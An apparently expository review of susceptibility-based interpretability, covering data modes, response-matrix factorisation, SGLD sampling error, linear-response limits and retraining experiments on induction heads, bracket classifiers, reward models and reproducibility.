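The sum runs over all pairs of a context pattern α and a continuation pattern β, including pairs taken from different modes. The product v_α(x)u_β(y), which the paper calls a propensity, depends only on the data. The constant χ̄ makes the token responses average to zero. The response to a pair of patterns is

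χ_αβ = −Cov[φ, Σ_x q(x) v_α(x) Σ_y u_β(y) ℓ_xy]

For the contrast mode in the example, the sum inside the covariance equals −0.29 times the total of two log odds. The first is the log odds of a capitalised word against a newline after C, and the second is the log odds of a newline against a capitalised word after N. The response therefore depends on how a head's excess loss varies with how well the network distinguishes the two contexts.

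The argument for clustering follows from the formula. For any mode with a non-zero singular value,

v_α(x) = (1/s_α) Σ_y q(y|x) u_α(y)

so two contexts with the same distribution of next tokens have the same weight in every such mode. If the same token follows both, its propensities match too, and its responses should be similar. Different tokens can also end up together if the important modes give them similar weights, as might happen with "will" and "must" after a subject. *Towards Spectroscopy* proposes this as the explanation for its 510 clusters.

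### How far the explanation holds

The formula is exact, but the step from similar modes to similar responses needs an extra assumption. The sum includes context patterns with a singular value of zero, which have no effect on q(y|x) but can still affect a token's response. The example has one of these, with weights of 0.71 for C and N and −1.41 for E. A capitalised word after C and a capitalised word after E therefore differ in response by

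0.87(χ₂₁ + χ₂₂) + 1.5(χ₃₁ + χ₃₂)

where 2 stands for the contrast pattern and 3 for the pattern with no effect on continuations. The second bracket has the larger coefficient.

If we count all the patterns, the distance between the propensities of two tokens in different contexts is √(1/q(x) + 1/q(x')), no matter how similar the contexts are. *Towards Spectroscopy* therefore compares propensities using only the patterns up to a cut-off. Its conclusion requires the network's response to the remaining patterns to be small.

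Chen and Murfet provide some support for this assumption. They prove, under conditions on the model's gradients, that estimates of a network's complexity are insensitive to modes below a certain size. They describe the inverse temperature as controlling how fine a structure the estimates can resolve. But their theorem doesn't cover the covariances of individual tokens. If it extends to susceptibilities, the two language-model studies may have worked at different resolutions, because nβ was 30 for the 3-million-parameter model and 3 for Pythia-14M.

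Even with a cut-off, the formula is simple only when one mode dominates. Every propensity is a product, so a token that follows two patterns must also have cross terms between them. If the matched pairs have propensities p₁₁ and p₂₂, the cross terms satisfy p₁₂p₂₁ = p₁₁p₂₂. *Towards Spectroscopy* lists small cross terms as a condition for a useful decomposition, but its own example does not meet it. For a capitalised word after C, the cross terms have propensities of 0.71 and 0.87, the same as the matched pairs.

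Induction is harder to capture with modes. Suppose "Mann" follows "Kay" in one email because the name appeared earlier, and "Smith" follows "John" in another for the same reason. A mode combines one list of context weights with one list of token weights, so it can't express a rule in which the correct token changes with the context. Copying therefore needs roughly one mode for each token that can be copied. An induction head copies all these tokens with one procedure, and its responses to the modes may be similar. That similarity would come from the network, since the modes themselves are different.

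Conversely, "Mann" may be equally likely after two contexts, in one because the full name occurred earlier and in the other because "Kay Mann" is a stock phrase in the corpus. If the two contexts have the same distribution of next tokens, the modes with non-zero singular values can't distinguish them, although different heads may make the two predictions. In this theory, "following for similar reasons" means having similar statistics, even if the network computes the predictions differently.

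We also can't infer modes from clusters, which are only indirect evidence of a shared mode. The propensities form an enormous list, which the network reduces to 32 responses in Pythia-14M, so very different lists can produce the same responses. *Towards Spectroscopy* acknowledges, for example, that two tokens will have similar susceptibilities if they differ only in a mode the network doesn't respond to.

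Nobody can check this against the full set of modes of natural text, because with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, the table for contexts of just three tokens has about 127 trillion columns. Chen and Murfet estimated some modes from samples of the Pile, and according to *Towards Spectroscopy* these involve punctuation, infinitives and newlines. A better test would be to train a small network on an artificial language with known modes and see whether the clusters match them.

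*Towards Spectroscopy* also shows that the average response over a category of tokens, such as closing brackets, approximates the response to a single mode if the category lines up with that mode and has little weight in the others.

Modes also describe contexts of one fixed length, but some patterns span several predictions. In HTML, *Towards Spectroscopy* finds separate clusters for the opening angle bracket, the tag name, attributes such as `class` and `href`, and the parts of the closing tag. A network must use the earlier parts to predict the later ones. The paper describes these clusters as linked, but that description comes from reading the examples, because the clustering algorithm doesn't measure links.

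### Splitting the response matrix into data and network

Modes also suggest a way to read a whole response matrix. Baker and colleagues write it as

X = CP

where each row of C describes one data probe as a combination of mode pairs, and each column of P gives one head's responses to those pairs. For a fixed training distribution, C depends only on the data probes, while P depends on the network and the chosen observables. Testing another network on the same data would change P but not C.

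Researchers can measure X, but not C or P. Baker and colleagues suggest that principal component analysis may recover the modes, or at least combinations of them, but it may well return only combinations. Suppose that two probes each upweight a different mode, and that heads A and B respond by (2, 1) to the first and (1, 2) to the second. Singular value decomposition of the matrix of these responses gives one pattern in which the heads respond equally (singular value 3) and another in which they respond by equal amounts in opposite directions (singular value 1). Neither pattern is the response to a single mode. Any invertible matrix R gives another valid factorisation of X, (CR)(R⁻¹P), so researchers can't identify the true one from the measurements alone.

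A second limitation of the original derivation is that it assumes a "concept shift", in which the continuations q(y|x) change but the frequencies of the contexts stay the same. A shift toward GitHub mostly changes the frequencies, by making Python contexts more common. Once a context is recognisably Python, the next token is distributed much as it already was in the training data. If every context revealed its source, the continuations wouldn't change at all, so the derivation would give C a row of zeros and predict no response to GitHub, although the measured responses are not zero.

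Later work supplies what is needed to close this gap. The formula in *Towards Spectroscopy* covers the upweighting of one token after one context, which makes that context more common. The averaging identity, which Wang and colleagues state for any probe distribution, extends it to whole sources. The entry of C for a source q' and a pair of patterns α and β is then

c_αβ = Σ q'(x, y) v_α(x) u_β(y) − (s_α if α = β, otherwise 0)

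This holds whether q' changes the continuations, the contexts or both, as long as every context in q' also occurs in the training data. Contexts of different lengths need separate sets of modes.

The factorisation therefore still holds, but its entries become harder to interpret. In the full-stop example, a shift toward context C doesn't change the continuations of any context, and a capitalised word still always follows C. Yet the shift has non-zero coefficients for five of the six pairs of patterns. The matched pair for the contrast mode has a coefficient of only 0.29, while the pattern that has no effect on continuations appears twice with a coefficient of 0.5. A large entry in the matrix C may therefore mean only that certain contexts have become more common, not that any pattern linking them to their continuations has become stronger.

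### Using a physical control parameter

Some data can vary in a direction that has a clear meaning, such as the density h of the grids that Hitchcock and colleagues used. They trained their transformer on densities spread evenly from 0.35 to 0.6, then perturbed h at different points in that range, with the whole network's loss at each point as the observable. The study therefore describes how the network responds to data, not what its components do.

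If K is the number of occupied sites in a grid and ℓ is the network's loss on it, the susceptibility for large n is approximately

χ(h) = −Cov_w[φ, Cov_grid(K, ℓ)] / (h(1 − h))

The inner covariance is taken over grids with the weights fixed, and the outer one is taken over sampled weights. The factor K appears because a small increase in density makes a grid more common in proportion to how many more occupied sites it has than average. At a density of 0.475, for example, raising h by 0.01 makes a grid with ten more occupied sites than average about 40 per cent more common.

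To first order, changing the density reweights the grids, so one could calculate the same number from the responses to every individual grid. The physical parameter provides a reason to choose these particular weights and a natural unit for the perturbation. By varying it, researchers can follow the response across a range of conditions and simulate new grids at any density, while reweighting a fixed dataset can't add grids that it lacks.

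Hitchcock and colleagues can also use the formula to choose which sites count toward K and which count toward the loss. They used this to separate the response at critical sites, which are essential to a path, from the total response. The total response changed sign at a density of about 0.475, while the critical-site response stayed positive across densities and was largest for sparse grids. A single reweighting of the training set would have given one number instead of these two curves.

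One weakness is that the network was trained on a mixture of densities, so its weights may not be at a minimum of the loss for any one of them, though the theory assumes they are.

For data without a natural parameter, Hitchcock and colleagues create one by "tilting" the distribution:

q_h(x) ∝ q(x) exp(hψ(x))

Here ψ is any measurable property of an example, and increasing h makes examples with a high value of ψ more common. They applied this to a network that predicts the motion of identical round particles falling and colliding in a two-dimensional box, using the network's loss on a chosen dataset as the observable. The susceptibility changed sign at about the time in training when the network learned to resolve collisions. This timing is weaker evidence than a retraining experiment, since other abilities may develop at the same time.

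Researchers could also apply tilting to text. If ψ counted repeated phrases, the perturbation would favour documents with many opportunities for induction. These opportunities would include copies of many different tokens, which no single mode can represent together. However, researchers have to specify the pattern in advance, and documents with many repeated phrases will also differ in other ways.

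### Changing where an agent starts

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied a network that learns by acting instead of by predicting text. It controls a mouse that must reach a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The reward shrinks the longer the mouse takes, and the mouse gets nothing if it runs out of time. Regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the network's own, replaces the loss.

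The perturbation slightly raises the probability of one starting position of mouse and cheese. The observable is one component's excess regret, the counterpart of a head's excess loss. The network has six components: three convolutional blocks (which process the image of the grid), two fully connected layers and a final layer that chooses the move. Elliott and colleagues interpret a positive susceptibility as an increase in a component's effective complexity, while Baker and colleagues would usually call it suppression.

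The training data also have a control parameter, α. A fraction 1 − α of episodes place the cheese in the top-left corner, and the rest place mouse and cheese at random. In the main example, α was 0.6. Training went through three phases, which were visible as drops in regret and spikes in estimated complexity:

| Point in training | Variance explained by first component | Parts of the network with the largest loadings |
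|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 68% | Second fully connected layer (0.97) |
| Phase 2 | 91% | First and second convolutional blocks (0.82, 0.55) |
| Start of phase 3 | 95% | Second and first convolutional blocks (0.73, 0.60) |
| End of phase 3 | 95% | First and second convolutional blocks (0.78, 0.60) |

In the first two phases, the network responded mainly to starting positions with the cheese above the mouse, to its left, or both, which is always the case when the cheese is in the corner. It began responding to other directions in the transition to phase 3. The starting positions then formed two clusters, which later merged as the responses became smaller. Elliott and colleagues argue that the network was still simplifying internally, even though its behaviour was close to optimal and hardly changing.

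They checked the structure in two other ways. Steering, which alters the network's activations to push it toward a different behaviour, was on average less effective against the directions that susceptibilities had picked out. The same directions also had the lowest regret under the sampled changes to the weights, but this test uses the same kind of sampling as the susceptibilities, so steering is the more independent check.

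The loadings in the table should be read with more caution. If Elliott and colleagues had standardised the six components, a pattern explaining 95 per cent of the variance could not have a loading above about 0.42. The loadings of 0.6 to 0.8 show that they did not, so the convolutional blocks may dominate partly because their raw responses are larger. The change in the set of starting positions that produce a response is better evidence, because it comes from comparing responses within the same components.

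As with density, the response to a small change in α combines simpler responses. Regret is an average over starting positions, so the response to raising α is the average response for random starts minus the average for corner starts. The parameter is useful mainly because it controls how well the network can do without learning to find the cheese. With α = 0, taking a shortest path to the top-left corner is optimal, and as α rises, finding the cheese reduces regret more. Researchers can therefore predict which groups of starts should matter before they look at the responses.

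An agent also differs from a language model because its own choices determine what it sees next. Upweighting a starting position adds the episodes that the current policy produces from there, and these change as the network's weights change. Elliott and colleagues extend the definition to changes in the rewards and in the rules by which one state leads to another. A change to the rules can affect every step of an episode, so reweighting the starting positions generally can't reproduce it. But their experiments focus on starting positions.

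## Do the measured responses predict what happens when the data are really changed?

Nearly all the responses described so far were calculated without retraining the networks. They can predict the effect of a real change in the data only if the sampled covariance is close to the exact one, the response stays proportional to the change over its full size, and the change moves the weights found by ordinary training roughly as it moves the posterior. A retraining experiment tests all three conditions together, so when a prediction fails it can be hard to tell why.

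### Errors in the sampled covariance

SGLD takes finite steps, which makes its samples spread too widely. In a direction where the loss has second derivative λ, each step shrinks the displacement from w₀ by the fraction

r = (ε/2)(nβλ + γ)

and then adds noise with variance ε. The displacement settles at a variance of 1/(1 − r/2) times the correct value. With the settings that Baker and colleagues used (ε = 0.001, nβ = 30, γ = 300), the variance is 8 per cent too large in a flat direction, where λ = 0. It is 82 per cent too large where λ = 50. Above about λ = 123, each step overshoots by so much that the displacement grows without limit. More draws can't remove this bias. Wang and colleagues acknowledge it in their reward-model study, and add that the standard convergence guarantees probably don't hold for networks with degenerate minima.

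Successive draws are also correlated. With these settings, the correlation in a flat direction is 0.85 between one displacement and the next, and 0.72 between their squares. If two losses both depend on squared displacements, and researchers record every step, 400 draws give about as much information about the losses' covariance as 126 independent draws. An observed correlation then has to reach about 0.18, instead of 0.1, before we can confidently distinguish it from zero.

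These figures describe single directions, and a network has millions, so we need to measure the overall error. The obvious test for a single example is to remove it, retrain the network and see how the losses on other examples change. Thousands of these runs would take too much compute, so *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* retrains a network on 100 random subsets of the training data instead. It predicts the resulting losses by adding up the influence scores of the examples in each subset, then computes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

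The researchers first tried this on an image classifier with 2 million parameters. Bayesian influence functions did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical influence function, and both methods beat two simpler ones. The Bayesian functions did slightly better than EK-FAC with small datasets and slightly worse with large ones. But the correlations varied substantially when the researchers repeated the whole experiment with new random seeds. They concede that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

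The results for language were weaker. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences and predicted the loss on 256 others. The average correlation was 0.110 for Bayesian influence functions, 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity, which multiplies the gradients of two examples together. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over SGLD settings. For the image classifier, by contrast, the scores were stable across settings as long as the sampler had converged and the first 100 draws were discarded.

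The settings may partly explain the 0.110. With nβ = 800 and γ = 50,000, the localising term outweighs the loss wherever λ is below 62.5. In those directions a Bayesian influence function is close to gradient similarity plus sampling noise, so we wouldn't expect it to do better than gradient similarity.

The experiment left out half the data, in units of whole sequences. It therefore doesn't directly test the influence of a single example, let alone that of a single token on a head.

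The two kinds of influence function sometimes give opposite signs for the same effect. For a test image of a lemon, the Bayesian estimate predicts that upweighting pictures of oranges will lower the loss, while EK-FAC predicts that it will raise it. The researchers suggest that both may be right at different resolutions, because oranges could help a network recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell lemons from oranges. Retraining with extra pictures of oranges would show which effect is larger.

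### How far the response stays linear

Even an exact covariance describes only an infinitesimal change. To find the first correction, let D = L' − L, the difference between the probe loss and the training loss. The first derivative of the observable's average is −nβ Cov[φ, D]. Each average inside this covariance itself changes by −nβ times its covariance with D, so differentiating again gives

(nβ)²(⟨φD²⟩ − 2⟨φD⟩⟨D⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨D²⟩ + 2⟨φ⟩⟨D⟩²)

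The bracket equals ⟨(φ − ⟨φ⟩)(D − ⟨D⟩)²⟩, the third joint cumulant of φ with D taken twice, written κ₃[φ, D, D]. The average after a change of size h is therefore

⟨φ⟩_h = ⟨φ⟩ − nβh Cov[φ, D] + ((nβh)²/2) κ₃[φ, D, D] − …

The new term is positive if the observable tends to be high wherever D is far from its average in either direction.

In the earlier one-weight network, suppose that the probe loss is three times as steep as the training loss (c = 3) and has its minimum at a = 2 instead of 0. With nβ = 10, the average excess loss starts at 0.05 and changes as follows:

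| Size of shift h | Change predicted by the susceptibility | Actual change in the posterior average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.0001 | −0.00008 |
| 0.01 | −0.001 | +0.0007 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | +0.117 |

A shift of one percentage point is enough to reverse the sign. The tighter confinement lowers the average in proportion to h, but the displaced minimum raises it in proportion to h², so the second effect soon dominates as h grows.

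The prediction is more accurate if we measure the excess loss from the new minimum. For h = 0.1, the minimum moves to 0.5, and the average excess loss around that point is 0.042, close to the predicted 0.04. In this example, the susceptibility predicts how tightly the data will constrain the weight after the shift, but not how much the move raises the loss on the original data. Researchers who retrain a network and then measure a head around its new weights are testing how well the susceptibility predicts this constraint, though the formal definition keeps the old weights as the reference point.

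The correction also explains why per-token responses give incomplete information about a large group of tokens. For a source, D is an average over tokens, so D² contains a product for every pair of tokens. If m tokens each gain the same small weight, the linear term grows roughly with m, while the correction can grow with m². A table of per-token susceptibilities contains no information about these pairs.

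Adding one more copy of a token to a corpus of a million tokens is a change of about h = 0.000001. With nβ = 30, nβh is 0.00003, compared with 1.5 for a shift of five percentage points toward a source. The loss on one token varies more across the posterior than the average loss on a source does, but it would have to vary about 50,000 times as much for the correction to be as large, relative to the linear term, as it is for the five-point shift.

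Neither Baker and colleagues' one-in-ten mixtures nor the agreement between their per-token and source-level estimates tests whether the response is linear, because all of these estimates are first-order. Researchers could estimate κ₃ from the draws they already have, but the estimate would be noisier than that of the covariance.

### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

*Patterning* uses the pseudoinverse of the response matrix to choose how to reweight the training data. If the desired change in the heads' average excess losses matches the head loadings of one principal component, the solution is to reweight each token in proportion to its score on that component. The paper tries this with the second component, which contrasts induction patterns with word endings.

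The researchers measured per-token susceptibilities in the finished 3-million-parameter model, on enough text for about 4,000 training steps. They then trained new models from scratch on the same text, repeating it for up to about 20,000 steps. In the loss, they gave tokens with scores below −2, which tend to be induction patterns, a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4. They kept the weight at 1 for tokens with positive scores and interpolated the weights for scores in between. They trained four models with each weighting and used the models with a weight of 1 throughout as the control.

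With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and scored higher on a measure of induction-style attention. The control models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The attention score doesn't depend on SGLD, so it is independent evidence that the reweighting changed the heads.

The experiment supports the link between the second component and induction. However, researchers might get much the same result by finding repeated word pairs directly and reweighting them, without measuring susceptibilities. Comparing the two methods would show what the susceptibilities add. The reweighting also used only one end of the component, since word endings kept their normal weight.

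With a weight of 0, the average susceptibilities for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed, though less than those for induction patterns.

The success is also slightly surprising in theory, because the posterior describes small movements around a finished network that already has induction heads, while the new models started from random weights and had to develop them. To connect the two, *Patterning* hypothesises that ordinary training tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours. The results are consistent with that hypothesis, but they test only the direction of the effect, because the researchers didn't predict how many steps earlier the heads would form.

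Two further experiments changed the text by hand. When the researchers replaced runs of spaces with single spaces and retrained the model, the "spacing fin" in the map of token responses lost its orderly structure. When they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, a similar fin appeared for brackets. These experiments show that susceptibilities change when the training data do, but the researchers didn't use susceptibilities to choose the edits. The map with the new fin was also based on the edited text, so the fin may partly reflect the unusual brackets in that text.

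### Choosing between two bracket algorithms

A harder test in *Patterning* uses small transformers that classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data omit strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as `))((`. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets of each type. The omitted strings show which method it has learned, because only a network that relies on counting accepts them.

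According to Bayesian theory, when two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with lower complexity. For large n,

log(odds of nesting over counting) ≈ (C_count − C_nest) log n

where C is the complexity estimate introduced earlier for heads, applied here to the whole network. If counting is more complex by 1, the odds in favour of nesting are about n to one. Adding examples that raise the complexity of one solution should therefore push training toward the other.

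The researchers measured how upweighting each training example affected the complexity of 30 trained networks, and looked for examples with very different effects on the two kinds of solution. They found two types. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and upweighting them raised the complexity of nesting. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of either kind, and the running count of closing brackets exceeds that of opening brackets for more of their length. Upweighting these raised the complexity of counting. The researchers then generated more strings of each type, added them to the training data, and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

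| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both changes to the data shifted the results in the intended direction, and all 100 networks learned to count when trained with extra "almost nested" strings. Counting and the alternative solution both classify these strings correctly, so the added data didn't simply rule out the alternative.

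The researchers also checked the mechanism by measuring complexity on the new datasets in 15 of the original networks. As predicted, the "almost nested" strings raised the complexity of nesting and left counting nearly unchanged. But the "almost equal" strings, which were predicted to make counting more complex, lowered the complexity of both solutions, nesting more than counting. This still favoured nesting, so the intervention succeeded even though the predicted effect on counting was wrong.

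*Patterning* suggests that the change may have been too large for a linear approximation. Or the generated strings may have differed in some important way from the examples the researchers had measured. Measuring susceptibilities for the generated strings, then adding those strings in smaller amounts, would help separate these explanations.

### Reweighting preferences in reward models

In the largest test, Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers even when these are worse. The researchers measured this bias with a benchmark called RM-Bench, where the longer or more formatted answer is the better one in Easy comparisons and the worse one in Hard comparisons.

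They calculated how upweighting each training pair would change the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then solved for weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, and retrained the model with those weights. A second version used the finer set of fifteen losses. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

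| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Weights from three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Weights from fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The three-loss version raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. As intended, it mostly shifted accuracy from the Easy comparisons to the Hard ones. Weighting pairs by answer length alone did much worse. It pushed Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy and lowered the RewardBench 2 score far more, so the susceptibilities evidently contained more information than answer length.

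The researchers also traced one side effect to particular examples. Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points on safety questions that the model should answer. They suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. When they reset the weights of these pairs to 1, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard comparisons remained.

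The study is a limited test of linear response, however. The predicted changes were about as large as the losses, and the researchers say that at this strength the theory gives only the direction of the reweighting. They chose the target and strength after trying several and checking the benchmark results, including those on RewardBench 2, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

In the three-loss version, 5.3 per cent of the pairs also had negative weights. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in these pairs, so the model was trained to prefer the answer originally rejected. Setting the negative weights to zero instead would show how much of the gain depends on the swapping.

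The same weights also raised Hard accuracy in other models, by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a model from a different family. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the original measurements, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The transfer also suggests that the weights capture something about the data that several models share, so their success is weaker evidence that the covariances describe one network's internal structure.

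The observables were all ordinary losses, none tied to a component. Ordinary losses generally change at first order when the optimum shifts, but a head's excess loss does not. The study therefore supports using Bayesian influence functions to choose data more than to interpret attention heads.

### Influential groups can have weak effects

Reweighting has worked less well with classical influence functions. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, which means declining to answer an unanswerable question. They used EK-FAC to predict which training examples would most increase or decrease abstention. They then doubled the weight of 2.5 per cent of the examples or deleted them, and compared the results with those from making the same changes to randomly chosen examples. They kept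 the order of the training data fixed.

The effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't produce a consistent relation between the size of the change and the size of the effect. But when Luo and colleagues kept the questions and rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage abstention, the models' behaviour changed much more. Rewriting influential examples also worked better than rewriting random ones.

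This result is a reason for caution about adding up first-order effects over a group, although it doesn't show that the linearity assumption failed. EK-FAC is also an approximation, and it predicted the probability of sample responses, while the experiment counted how often the models abstained. The contrast with the reward models isn't straightforward either, because Wang and colleagues reweighted the whole dataset and reversed some of the pairs. Reversing a pair is more like rewriting an answer than changing its weight.

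### The missing test for data sources

The induction experiment reweighted tokens, the bracket experiment added whole examples, and the reward-model study reweighted pairs of answers. None of them retrained a language model on a shifted source mixture and compared the changes in its heads with the heads' source-level susceptibilities. Hitchcock and colleagues came closest when they retrained their grid model with more sparse grids, but they measured the network's overall performance, not its components.

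Training new models from scratch would make the comparison difficult, because heads with the same label can develop different functions in different runs. It would be easier to continue training one model on mixtures with, say, one, two or five percentage points more code. Researchers could then re-estimate each head's average excess loss and see where the changes stop being proportional to the shift. They would also need to repeat each training run, because training on the same mixture in a different order may produce a different result.

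### Are responses reproducible when training continues?

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* focuses on this last concern, objecting that susceptibilities don't come from repeated continuations of training. If continuations differed from each other as much as networks do, we would learn little about any particular network from a measured response.

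The experiment used a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 97. Training continued from each of 114 checkpoints in 20 training runs, three times with a temporary disturbance and three times without. Each disturbed continuation was paired with an undisturbed one that used the same batches of data. The response was the difference in log test loss between the two after 500 further steps.

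The disturbance tripled the weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights toward zero, for 200 steps. It did not change the data, and the response concerned the whole network rather than a component.

To measure reproducibility, the study divides the variance between saved points by the sum of that variance and the variance between continuations, after removing differences between whole runs:

0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0094) = 0.934

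A value of 1 would mean that repeated continuations always gave the same response. After 500 steps the value was 0.934 (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 0.97), so responses were highly reproducible. It fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, mainly because the continuations increasingly differed from one another.

The paper also reports that fifteen measurements of a network's weights, activations and gradients helped predict how its response would vary within a training run. They also seemed to give a 16.1 per cent improvement in matching networks from different runs that would respond alike, but 30 per cent of control trials with partly shuffled measurements did at least as well. The fifteen measurements didn't include susceptibilities, so this result doesn't show that susceptibilities would fail the same test.

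Defenders of the posterior approach can reply that a susceptibility is meant to describe an average, which may follow the prediction even when individual continuations vary widely. At 2,000 steps, for example, averaging the responses of ten continuations would raise the reproducibility figure from 0.53 to about 0.92. The induction experiment also somewhat supports this reply, since the effect of reweighting was clear across groups of four models trained from different random starts.

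But this doesn't show that the posterior average equals the average over training runs. SGLD samples weights around one finished network, while training follows a path that depends on its starting point, learning rate and weight decay. More precise sampling would improve the estimate of the posterior average, but it wouldn't move that average closer to the average over training runs.

One could also reply that susceptibilities were meant to describe the structure of a trained network, not to forecast training. The objection would then not apply, since a description of which heads respond to similar data can be useful without being a forecast. But anyone who uses susceptibilities to choose training data can't give this reply, because that use depends on what happens when training is run again.
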